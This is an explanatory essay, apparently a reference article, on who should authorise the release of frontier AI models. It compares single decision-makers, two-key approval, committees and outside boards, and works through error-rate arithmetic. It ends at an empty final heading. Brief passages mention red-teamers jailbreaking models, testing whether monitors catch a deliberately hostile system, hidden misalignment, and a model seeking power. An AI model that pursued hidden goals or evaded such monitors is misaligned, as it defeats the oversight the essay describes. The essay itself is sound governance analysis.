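# One decision-maker or a committee: who decides whether an AI model is released

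## How a frontier model gets from testing to release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable in existence when its developer finishes it. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. The abilities that make such a model useful to a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's computers, so developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Because the tests do not measure the danger exactly and safeguards do not remove all of it, someone has to review the results, accept the remaining risk, and approve the release. Companies differ in who has that authority and who else can stop or reverse the decision.

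A developer has several options. It can release the model to everyone, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy and run. It can limit access to customers it has vetted, then add more while it watches for abuse. It can delay release until the safeguards improve. Or it can keep the model inside the company, where staff use it to write code and run research.

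Restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from outside criminals but does little to stop it from causing damage from inside the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was describing separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. One model may therefore need several decisions, and customers see only the final one, on external deployment.

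Developers' frontier safety policies describe how they make these decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards for deployment and some kind of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The policies change often. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and was still classifying models under it in September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

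### One model's route

Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented company that works roughly the way OpenAI does.

The company's evaluation team starts with capability tests, which are meant to find out how much Heron could help someone trying to cause harm. The team therefore tests a variant that almost never refuses a request, and gives it the best tools available. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets a score for each test in advance as a warning sign. If the results call for more testing, it adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, outside evaluations, or red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points. The results help determine whether a model has crossed defined thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model crosses the High threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known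 threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Even thorough testing gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

The team sends its results, in a capabilities report, to an internal committee of senior staff. The committee can conclude that Heron has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Reaching a conclusion may take weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top threshold for hacking. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold, which triggered stronger safeguards. Company staff do most of this testing, but outside organisations do some. In November 2026, OpenAI described in *Our first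 phase of embedded assessments* a pilot in which four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Suppose Heron crosses the High threshold for biology. The safeguards team lists the ways someone could use it to cause a disaster, matches each with a defence, and decides how well that defence must work. To stop a malicious user, the company can train Heron to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask it, or restrict who gets an account. Red-teamers then try to trick the model into answering anyway (a "jailbreak") and record how much effort each success takes, while engineers measure how quickly they can fix a weakness once they know about it. The team treats a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful ends on its own, as a separate problem with separate tests. Red-teamers might build a deliberately hostile version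 of the system and check whether the monitors catch it.

The testing leads to a written report. OpenAI's safeguards report sets out the ways the model could lead to harm, the evidence that the defences work, the known gaps in that evidence, and an assessment of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Someone must accept that remaining risk for the model to be released. Anthropic's experts instead draft a risk report every three to six months that covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and colleagues then look for flaws in the reasoning.

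These documents are arguments more than measurements. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a series of numbered claims, several of them hedged. One is that certain training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden, pervasive misalignment. OpenAI wants the paperwork for its most advanced training runs to grow into safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, however, it calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Whoever reads Heron's file will have to judge how good its arguments are, and two competent readers may disagree.

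The committee reads both reports and writes a reasoned recommendation for the company's leadership. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or narrower terms of release. For Heron, it proposes narrower terms, with release to vetted laboratories first and to everyone else once the jailbreak defences work better.

The chief executive then decides. She may accept the narrower terms or open Heron to everyone, which would be an override, a decision against the reviewers' recommendation. Either way, she accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written around Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring that risk down. The company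 must also record why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undo that reasoning. The commitment has force, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "acceptable", and the same document leaves whether a model has crossed a threshold to "holistic judgment".

The board of directors comes last. It oversees management on behalf of the company and its owners. Heron's executives report the decision to the board, which can demand more information. Some companies' rules also let the board order a different course.

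### Five powers over a release

Several people have now had some say over Heron. A phrase like "the board oversees releases" could describe almost any of their roles, because "oversight" can mean at least five distinct powers.

An adviser reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation that the decision-maker can reject. The decision-maker is the person or body whose approval is enough, under the rules, to release the model. Someone with a veto can stop a release by withholding consent beforehand, while a higher body with the power of reversal can undo a decision after it is made. Someone who is only informed receives an account of what happened. A director informed of a release can still object, resign or use some other power, but being informed doesn't itself affect the decision.

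Veto and reversal are the easiest pair to confuse, because either can end with Heron off the market. The difference is what happens when nobody acts: Heron stays unreleased if the head of safety holds a veto, but stays available if the board holds a power of reversal. To withdraw it, the directors must learn of the problem, meet, and agree to act against their own chief executive. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or erase what users have already learned from the model. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and reversal helps with such harms only if it comes before they occur.

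If nobody may decide on a release until an advisory committee reports, the committee could block the release by never finishing its report, even though its formal role is only to advise. OpenAI's rules prevent this by letting the leadership decide without the committee.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company makes a false release when it releases a model it should have held, and a false hold when it holds a model it should have released.

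A false release can be catastrophic. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. False holds also do harm, but it is harder to see because nobody observes the good that an unreleased model would have done. Researchers go without a tool, and defenders go without a strong hacking model that they would have used to find and repair their own weaknesses. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but it is a serious one, and it means that safety can be a reason to release a model as well as a reason to hold it.

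Reducing false releases tends to increase false holds, and vice versa, because the evidence does not cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones. For example, reviewers might give twenty candidate models risk scores from 0 to 10. Four of the models are too dangerous to release, and they score 5, 7, 8 and 9. Of the sixteen safe models, twelve score 4 or less, three score 5 or 6, and one scores 7. A company that holds every model scoring 7 or more makes one false release (the dangerous model that scored 5) and one false hold. If it holds every model scoring 5 or more, it makes no false releases but four false holds. Once the evidence is in, the company can only choose the threshold, and no threshold here eliminates both errors. Better tests could eliminate both by separating the two groups' scores, which is the main reason to spend money on evaluation.

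Developers do weigh unnecessary precautions against missed dangers, though they seldom describe it that way. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This policy accepts some unnecessary precautions in order to miss fewer dangers, and it depends heavily on what counts as ruling something out. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such findings were getting harder to make with confidence and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Who makes a finding matters more when it depends on judgement.

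### Five ways to arrange the decision

Suppose three people have read Heron's file. The chief executive and the head of security favour release, and the head of safety opposes it. Each row of the table applies a different rule to these same three opinions.

| Arrangement | Rule | Result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision-maker | The chief executive's yes is enough, and she need not consult anyone | Release |
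| Advised decision-maker | The chief executive decides after reviewers have made a recommendation | Release, with the objection on file |
| Two-key approval | The chief executive and the head of safety must both agree | Hold |
| Majority vote | Any two of the three must agree | Release |
| Unanimity | All three must agree | Hold |

The first two rows end the same way because an adviser cannot stop the chief executive. But taking advice leaves a record, so if Heron later does harm, directors, regulators and courts can read what the head of safety wrote and ask why the chief executive went ahead.

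Two-key approval requires two named people to agree, so the important design choice is who those two people are. If the head of security had been the one to object, the two-key rule in the table would have allowed Heron's release, while unanimity would still have blocked it. Majority vote gives nobody a veto, so a model can be released even if the chief executive objects, which may be one reason a company would hesitate to adopt this rule.

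Most real systems combine these forms. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after receiving a committee's advice, and the board may reverse the decision. The committee's chair has the final say on what it recommends. Anthropic requires the approval of both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial interest in the company. The board's approval may be decided by majority vote, as is usual for boards.

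## The case for one accountable decision-maker

The classic case for putting one person in charge comes from a dispute about the American presidency. While the states were deciding whether to adopt the new constitution, many people wanted the president to share power with a council. Alexander Hamilton argued against a council in *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay addressed to New Yorkers and dated 15 March 1788.

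His first argument was about what he called energy. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one man than to any larger number, and that each added member weakens them. People often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it. If they were consulted and disapproved, defeating the plan becomes a matter of pride. A council could therefore slow everything down even if no member meant harm.

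Hamilton's second argument was that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". Officials are held to account by public censure or legal punishment, and he thought censure mattered more because officials prove untrustworthy far more often than they commit crimes. Both depend on knowing who is to blame. A leader with a council can always say that the council overruled him, and few outsiders will bother to check. In New York the governor shared only the power to appoint officials with a council. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was at fault.

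Hamilton aimed these arguments mainly at executives of equal rank, like the two consuls of ancient Rome, but he thought they had "considerable weight" against any council whose consent the leader needs. They therefore apply to both majority vote and two-key approval. His view of purely advisory councils is less clear. He counted New Jersey among the states with a single executive because he read its constitution as leaving the governor free to ignore his council. Yet he called a council "almost always a cloak" for a leader's faults. He would probably accept a decision-maker with advisers only if everyone could tell the advice from the decision.

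Hamilton was campaigning, and his evidence was thin. He admitted that the history of other nations offered "little instruction", and that Rome's consuls had quarrelled less than one would expect, partly because they divided the work between them. He also made a large exception for legislatures, where he thought speed was "oftener an evil than a benefit" because disagreement makes the majority stop and think. Someone who accepts his argument must still decide whether releasing a model is an executive or a legislative act. Cutting off access to a model while criminals are exploiting it is plainly executive. Deciding whether the public should bear a new risk looks more like legislation. A defender of the single decision-maker can reply that the legislation is the company's general policy on acceptable risk, which a board can debate for as long as it likes before one person applies it to each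 model.

### The official who signs

The US government uses a version of this arrangement for its own computer systems. The rules are in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Before an agency runs a system, a senior "authorizing official" must decide whether the risk is acceptable, including the risk to other organisations and to the country. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare health programme, this official is the chief information officer.

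The official receives an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. She must consult whoever manages risk across the whole agency, then issue a signed decision on whether the system may operate and on what terms. She must also specify when the permission expires or how often she must review it, and which events would require her to reconsider. The terms can limit the number of users, require extra logging, or allow only a short trial. She can also refuse permission, which halts a system already running, or rescind it later if the operators break the terms.

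A designated representative can do almost all of this work for the official, but cannot make the final decision or sign the document. Signing means accepting the risk, which under the framework "cannot be delegated to other officials". The assessors may well understand the system better than the official does, but the rule ensures that someone senior enough to refuse is personally accountable for the consequences.

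The framework lets two or more officials authorise a system together if they document their agreement, for example when organisations run the system in partnership. NIST also warns that an authorizing official may take a narrow view and miss risks to the wider organisation. This is one reason she must consult the agency's risk managers, who may sit as a committee. She is therefore an advised decision-maker, in the terms used for Heron.

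### The directly responsible individual

Apple is the best-known company to build this idea into everyday work. *How Apple works* (Lashinsky, 2011) draws on dozens of interviews, mostly off the record, with former employees and others close to the company. Apple staff spoke of the "directly responsible individual", or DRI, for each piece of work. A former employee said any effective meeting produced a list of actions with a DRI's name beside each. According to Lashinsky, the company had no committees. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, told new vice-presidents that "reasons stop mattering" at their level, whereas a janitor who fails to empty the bins may explain that someone changed the locks.

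Apple applied the principle harshly when products failed. In 2008 it launched MobileMe, an email and synchronisation service that lost users' messages. Jobs berated the team in an auditorium and named a new head on the spot. Four years later Apple apologised for its new maps application. Lashinsky (2012), in *Inside Apple's major shakeup*, reported that Scott Forstall, the DRI for Maps and the voice assistant Siri, was leaving. Lashinsky had heard that Forstall refused to sign the apology. Forstall had reportedly also fallen out with Apple's chief designer, so Maps may not have been the only reason he left.

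These cases show that a company can quickly find and remove a named person, but having a DRI did not stop Apple from launching two bad products. Users could wait for a better map, but the victims of a dangerous AI model might have no such remedy. A DRI is also not necessarily the decision-maker. By Lashinsky's account, Jobs made every critical decision himself, so a DRI could lose his job over a launch that someone else had approved. If an AI company names a head of safety as responsible for a release but leaves the decision with the chief executive, it has given the public the wrong name.

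### What one decision-maker might do better

A single decision-maker can respond faster when risks change within hours of a release. If attackers find a way around Heron's safeguards on a Saturday night, that person can restrict access before a committee can meet. Lashinsky reported that Apple's executives had changed prices 48 hours before a launch.

FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud computing services for federal agencies, may look like a test of this argument. Until 2024, its main decision-making body was a board of the chief information officers of two departments and a third agency, MeriTalk reported. Under the White House memorandum that FedRAMP now follows, the board that replaced it sets requirements and generally stays out of individual approvals. The programme's director signs some authorisations and an agency's authorizing official signs others, though agencies can still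 act jointly. In late 2024, final authorisation was taking more than a year and nearly 90 services were waiting. By September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cleared the backlog and cut final review to under 30 days.

Much of that improvement probably had other causes. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and focused on giving agencies the information to judge it themselves. The old board had also shut down nearly a year before the process that replaced it was ready, which created a bottleneck. The figures do not separate the effect of requiring a single signature from the effects of more staff and a less demanding review.

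The argument from speed is also a much stronger reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person release it. A week's delay before launch usually does less harm than a week in which criminals can freely use a dangerous model. A company could let any one of several executives withdraw Heron and still require all of them to agree before releasing it.

**Coherence.** A release involves trade-offs between safety, security, usefulness and cost, and one person can weigh them all together. A committee can reach a conclusion that contradicts its own findings, even when every member reasons well. Suppose a later version of Heron should be released only if its jailbreak defences and its monitoring are both good enough, and three executives vote. One thinks both are good enough, one thinks only the defences are, and one thinks only the monitoring is. A majority then finds each safeguard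 good enough, but a majority also votes against release.

| | Are the defences good enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of security | Yes | No | No |
| Head of safety | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the committee approves the defences and a majority approves the monitoring, yet a majority opposes release. If the committee votes on the defences and monitoring separately and follows the results, it releases the model. If it votes directly on release, it withholds the model, with no failed requirement in its minutes to explain why. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The committee can avoid it by deciding in advance which question to vote on, but that choice of procedure then determines the outcome.

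A single decision-maker never faces this problem, since she makes both the findings and the conclusion herself. Her judgments may be consistent and still be wrong. In the table, the chief executive's judgments are consistent, but both of her colleagues think she has missed something.

**A named decision-maker can be held to account.** This is Hamilton's second argument and the stated purpose of the government's signing rule. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page describes the aim of the authorisation step as providing accountability by requiring a senior official to judge the risk. Accountability can also affect the decision itself. Someone who knows that investigators will one day read her reasons has cause to read the safeguards report closely and to ask for another test when an answer seems weak. Experiments and the experience of British banking regulation provide evidence on whether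 people do take more care when they decide alone.

Giving the decision to one person prevents a committee from blocking a release by never finishing its work. On a committee, a doubtful member can keep asking for another study, and nobody has to defend a refusal. Hamilton feared that an "artful cabal" within a council could paralyse a government in this way. *M-24-15 Section VII. Roles and Responsibilities*, part of the FedRAMP memorandum, addresses a similar danger by directing the new board of up to seven members to seek consensus but also to adopt procedures for reaching final decisions without it. OpenAI's rule that its leadership may decide without waiting for its advisory committee serves the same purpose.

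A single decision-maker can also delay a release. FedRAMP blamed a few overburdened agency security teams for holding up changes to cloud services across the government, even though agencies had authorizing officials. With a named official, at least everyone knows who is responsible for the pending decision. A committee with a deadline and a majority rule would also avoid much of the delay, so the risk of delay is an argument against requiring unanimity more than against committees. The harm also depends on the model, because delaying a dangerous one prevents a false release.

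### When the decision-maker profits from the launch

The main objection is that the person who answers for a release also gains from it. Heron's chief executive may own shares that rise in value when the model sells. Her reputation depends on keeping up with rivals, and she may have promised investors a launch date. She therefore has a personal interest in judging the residual risk acceptable.

NIST deals with part of this problem by barring an authorizing official from also being the owner of the system she authorises. But NIST also expects her to control the system's budget or run the work that depends on it, so she will often want the system in use. A similar rule at an AI company might disqualify the head of the product team but still let the chief executive approve a release.

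Defenders of the single decision-maker reply that outsiders can discipline a known individual better than a group. A board can dismiss her, a court can ask what she knew when she signed, and newspapers can name her. Hamilton argued that a lone executive would be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected" than a council. He also doubted that a small council offers any protection, because a skilful leader can unite six or a dozen people behind a shared interest, and together they have more influence than one person. His point also applies to a release committee whose members all own shares in the company, because they have the same conflict of interest as the chief executive and it is harder to see.

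The reply holds only if outsiders can find out what she knew. Federal agencies must keep the authorisation decision and the evidence behind it, and make them available to other officials. A company may keep its equivalent file private, in which case publicity can do little until a leak or a lawsuit reveals what the file contains.

The case for a single decision-maker also assumes that somebody has the power and the will to hold that person to account. Hamilton included "a due dependence on the people" among his conditions for a safe executive. Forstall answered to a boss, but a chief executive who chose most of her own directors, or whose investors care mainly about growth, may in practice answer to nobody.

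Even a willing board or court may be unable to impose a penalty large enough to deter a chief executive from a risky release. Suppose that releasing Heron is worth $50 million to her, that the chance of disaster is 2%, and that she would have a 50% chance of being held to account for one. Her overall chance of punishment is then 1%, so the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to outweigh the gain. Making her the only signatory might raise the chance of being held to account to 100%, but the necessary penalty would still be $2.5 billion, which is more than most people have to lose. This calculation understates what restrains her, because prison and disgrace weigh more than money and most people do not want to cause a disaster in the first place. It still suggests that naming one accountable person helps less when the harm is rare and enormous.

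The threat of dismissal can also make a chief executive less careful. Directors may dismiss her for holding back a model while a competitor takes her customers, and the lost revenue will appear in the next quarter's accounts. If she instead releases a model with a 2% risk of disaster, the accounts won't show that risk, and 98 times out of 100 no disaster will follow. The threat would make her careful only if the board were willing to punish a reckless release that turned out well.

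## The case for shared authority

People who want to share the release decision give four reasons why even a conscientious chief executive should not decide alone: she has a stake in launching, she cannot judge all the evidence herself, her staff may be afraid to contradict her, and the public bears much of the risk. Some of these reasons support adding a second approver inside the company, while others require that someone outside it be able to block a release.

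### A stake in launching

The conflict of interest is strongest when a delay becomes expensive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary in Fortune, imagines a company that has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall coming in the quarter's results. Sharma asks who can insist on a delay, and whether the delay would hold if the chief executive objected.

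The same pressure can distort the evidence before it reaches her. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who build a model often evaluate it too, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Because a pause is so costly, whoever applies the safety policy also has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Heron's chief executive could be scrupulous and still approve a release based on a slanted report.

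A second signature helps only if the second person has different interests. The head of product would probably share the first person's bias. The head of safety is a better choice, but she may own shares too, and the chief executive may set her pay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a challenger whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. At a company that pays its staff partly in shares, hardly any employee fully meets that condition, so the argument favours an outsider.

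A bad launch can hurt the company as well. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors could see those mistakes at once, but they can't see a small risk of disaster, which doesn't appear in the quarterly accounts either.

### More evidence than one person can judge

Heron's file covers laboratory biology, hacking, and whether the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. An executive with a doctorate in biology might spot a badly designed laboratory study but miss an equally bad alignment test. Groups may also gain accuracy by pooling their members' estimates, but the argument for including people with different expertise doesn't depend on that.

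The chief executive can ask experts for advice, as the government's authorizing officials do, but she must still decide which expert to believe. Suppose the head of biosecurity thinks the safeguards report overlooks a way to misuse Heron, and the chief executive finds that scenario far-fetched. If she is free to reject the advice, the person who knows less about the risk makes the decision. Giving the head of biosecurity a veto would leave the biological question to the specialist.

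Specialists with vetoes each look mainly at one danger, and none of them has the job of weighing the benefits. Their expertise is therefore a good reason to give them the last word on findings in their own fields, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, since that question falls outside those fields.

### Protection for the person who objects

An adviser who opposes a launch has to persuade someone who wants it and may control her career. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. If the head of safety holds a veto, she can stop Heron without persuading anyone, and the people who want to launch it must convince her.

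Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a deployment. They do not count the ability to warn, audit or recommend as control. One of their models is the "andon cord" on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to halt the factory without being punished for it.

A veto protects only the person who holds it, and only if the chief executive cannot easily replace her, so the engineer who found the problem may still be at risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore disclose challengers' names to an outside supervisor but not to the public, and would publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning. They also insist that every decision have an identifiable owner and that a committee does not count as one. Their scheme draws on both sides of the debate by making one named person answer for approving a release while letting others block it.

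### Consent from the people at risk

If Heron helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have dealt with the company. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They compare AI with food and medicines, where governments do not let manufacturers alone judge whether their products are safe. Google had just reported that one of its models might soon reach a critical threshold, and they found it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold and would judge whether the model had crossed it.

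This argument does not support a committee of executives, because five executives have no more right than one to accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Outside experts do not represent the public either, unless a public body has appointed them. Newman and colleagues mostly ask for a wider group, drawn from government, universities and civil society, to help set and oversee the thresholds. Under that arrangement, a single person could still apply the thresholds to each model.

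### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known example of shared control is in the American nuclear forces. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) sets out a rule meant to stop anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon, by mistake or on purpose. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* likewise bars anyone from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone. In missile silos, the rule is built into the equipment, with the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

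Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so the rule guards against honest mistakes as well as sabotage. The rule allows an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten the staff or the security of the weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

The two-person rule offers little protection against a mistake that both people share. Two officers with the same training, looking at the same false reading, will probably agree. The rule also doesn't require them to judge whether a launch is wise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) calls for measures to prevent any deliberate launch except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". If a valid order rests on a false alarm, a crew that follows its procedures will carry it out. The American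 president can give that order alone, and the two-person rule applies to the people who carry it out.

An AI company could use such a rule to stop a single engineer from publishing Heron's weights or sending customers an untested version. The rule is a much weaker precedent for having two people judge whether Heron is safe enough to release, because if the testers missed a jailbreak, it will be missing from the file both approvers read. A second approver adds more if she can order her own tests or hear from people the first approver has not consulted.

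### Proposals for AI companies

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider a board that could review model releases and perhaps veto or delay them. Management can disband an internal board at any time. An external board can be a separate legal entity whose decisions bind the company by contract, although a company that defied it would face only a claim for breach of contract. When the paper was written, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, was the only ethics board with binding powers. Schuett and his co-authors expected few companies to accept such a strong check.

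Weaker boards have a discouraging record. Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, could embarrass the company but evidently could not make it consult the board before announcing a product. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

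A board risk committee is a permanent group of company directors who oversee how management handles risk. Directors can replace the chief executive, but most work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they supervise. As a remedy, Schuett proposes an internal audit team, independent of management, that would tell the directors how far to trust what the executives report. The team would have no veto and would not decide on releases.

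*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates and override controls among the things an internal audit team could examine. Auditors might find, for example, that Heron's managers had skipped a required approval. Checking who holds which powers costs less than testing a model, and the findings stay valid longer because decision rights change less often than jailbreaks. A fully outsourced team may be more independent, but the company must show its secrets to outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

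Internal audit is also the last of the "three lines of defense", a scheme common in banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts it to AI companies. Research and product managers handle the risks of their own work, risk and legal staff support and challenge them, and auditors check both groups. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the scheme reduces risk. He also reports the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for managing AI risk between executives. The scheme adds people to check a decision-maker's work without replacing her.

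Experts supported these ideas in a 2023 survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. Some questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Practice | Agree | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of the company's governance | 86.5% | 2.7% | 37 |
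| Internal audit team reporting to the board | 86.3% | 5.9% | 51 |
| At least two people make critical decisions | 84.2% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 38 |

These figures are less impressive when compared with the average for all 50 practices, which was 85.2%. Respondents approved of nearly everything, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that this was partly because of the abstract wording. Respondents could also support both a committee and a single accountable executive without having to choose between them. The item on two people included changes to training data and to live systems as examples, which makes it closer to the nuclear rule than to a vote on residual risk. One respondent proposed stronger controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's own governance process had found potentially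 harmful.

Experts have endorsed these structures, but companies have been slower to adopt them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at only three of twelve developers, and that the chief executive had substantial discretion in most cases.

The newer proposals put more weight on the power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can do this, whose authority would come first from a contract and later from law. For now they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers. Sharma would have boards specify who can impose a pause, who can override it, and what happens to managers who bypass it. Any override would need a named decision-maker and written reasons before the release.

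### Slow committees and friendly appointees

Critics object, with some reason, that committees take too long and that whoever appoints the members ends up controlling them. Schuett accepts that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent.

The harm a slow committee does depends partly on what happens by default when it doesn't act. Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding quorum or majority can bias an ethics board towards inaction. If Heron goes on sale unless the board objects, inaction means release, and managers gain by sending documents late. Managers have a reason to send them early if Heron instead stays inside the company until the board agrees. A default to hold therefore suits anyone who fears false releases more than false holds. It also lets a hostile member block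 a launch by not attending, so the rules need a deadline after which the directors must take up the case. Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, so that the company can afford to hold the model if it needs to.

The ethics-board proposal has several defences against capture. A special committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Members could serve fixed terms, and nobody could remove them for what they decided. Meta's Oversight Board has three-year terms, renewable twice, and Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut the board's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. Outside members don't have to fear for their jobs, but they know less about the company and may see only what managers choose to show them.

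Protecting board members from outside control also makes them harder to hold to account. A board that picks its own successors and cannot lose its funding might block good models for years without answering to anyone. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would help, though it would make things harder for members who want to object quietly.

### Where the two positions part

Few people on either side want a chief executive with no advisers or a committee with no named members. They disagree on five narrower points:

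- **Accuracy:** whether several people judge a file like Heron's better than one well-advised person, or mostly repeat each other's mistakes.
- **Which error matters more:** whether preventing a false release is worth the extra false holds that come with each added veto.
- **Responsibility:** whether people take less care when they share a decision, and whether outsiders can still tell whom to blame.
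- **Treatment of dissent:** whether it is enough to record an objection that the decision-maker must answer for ignoring, or whether the objector needs the power to stop the release.
- **Independence:** whether anyone whom the company pays or appoints can be independent enough to refuse, and who would hold a truly independent person to account.

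## How the approval rule changes the errors made

Some of the disagreement about accuracy, and about which error matters more, is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each of Heron's reviewers approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.2. Nobody knows the real figures, but these show how the approval rule alone changes the errors. A reviewer who decides alone would hold back 10% of safe models and release 20% of unsafe ones.

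If two reviewers must both approve a release, and we assume for now that they judge independently, an unsafe model gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe model gets both approvals 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the company wrongly holds 19% of safe models. If either reviewer's approval is enough, the company wrongly holds 1% of safe models and releases 36% of unsafe ones. If a majority of three reviewers must approve, an unsafe model gets through 10.4% of the time (0.8% with all three approving and 9.6% with exactly two). By the same calculation, the company wrongly holds 2.8% of safe models.

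The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Rule | False hold rate | False release rate | Safe models held | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| Both of two | 19% | 4% | 171 | 4 |
| Either of two | 1% | 36% | 9 | 36 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 25 | 10 |
| All of three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 244 | 1 |

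The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analysed both two-reviewer rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only the projects that the first has passed. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other. They proved that, for reviewers of fixed ability, a hierarchy accepts fewer good projects as well as fewer bad ones. Two-key approval is a hierarchy, so it always increases false holds. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer, but the company must find two more people who can judge the file.

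### What each error costs

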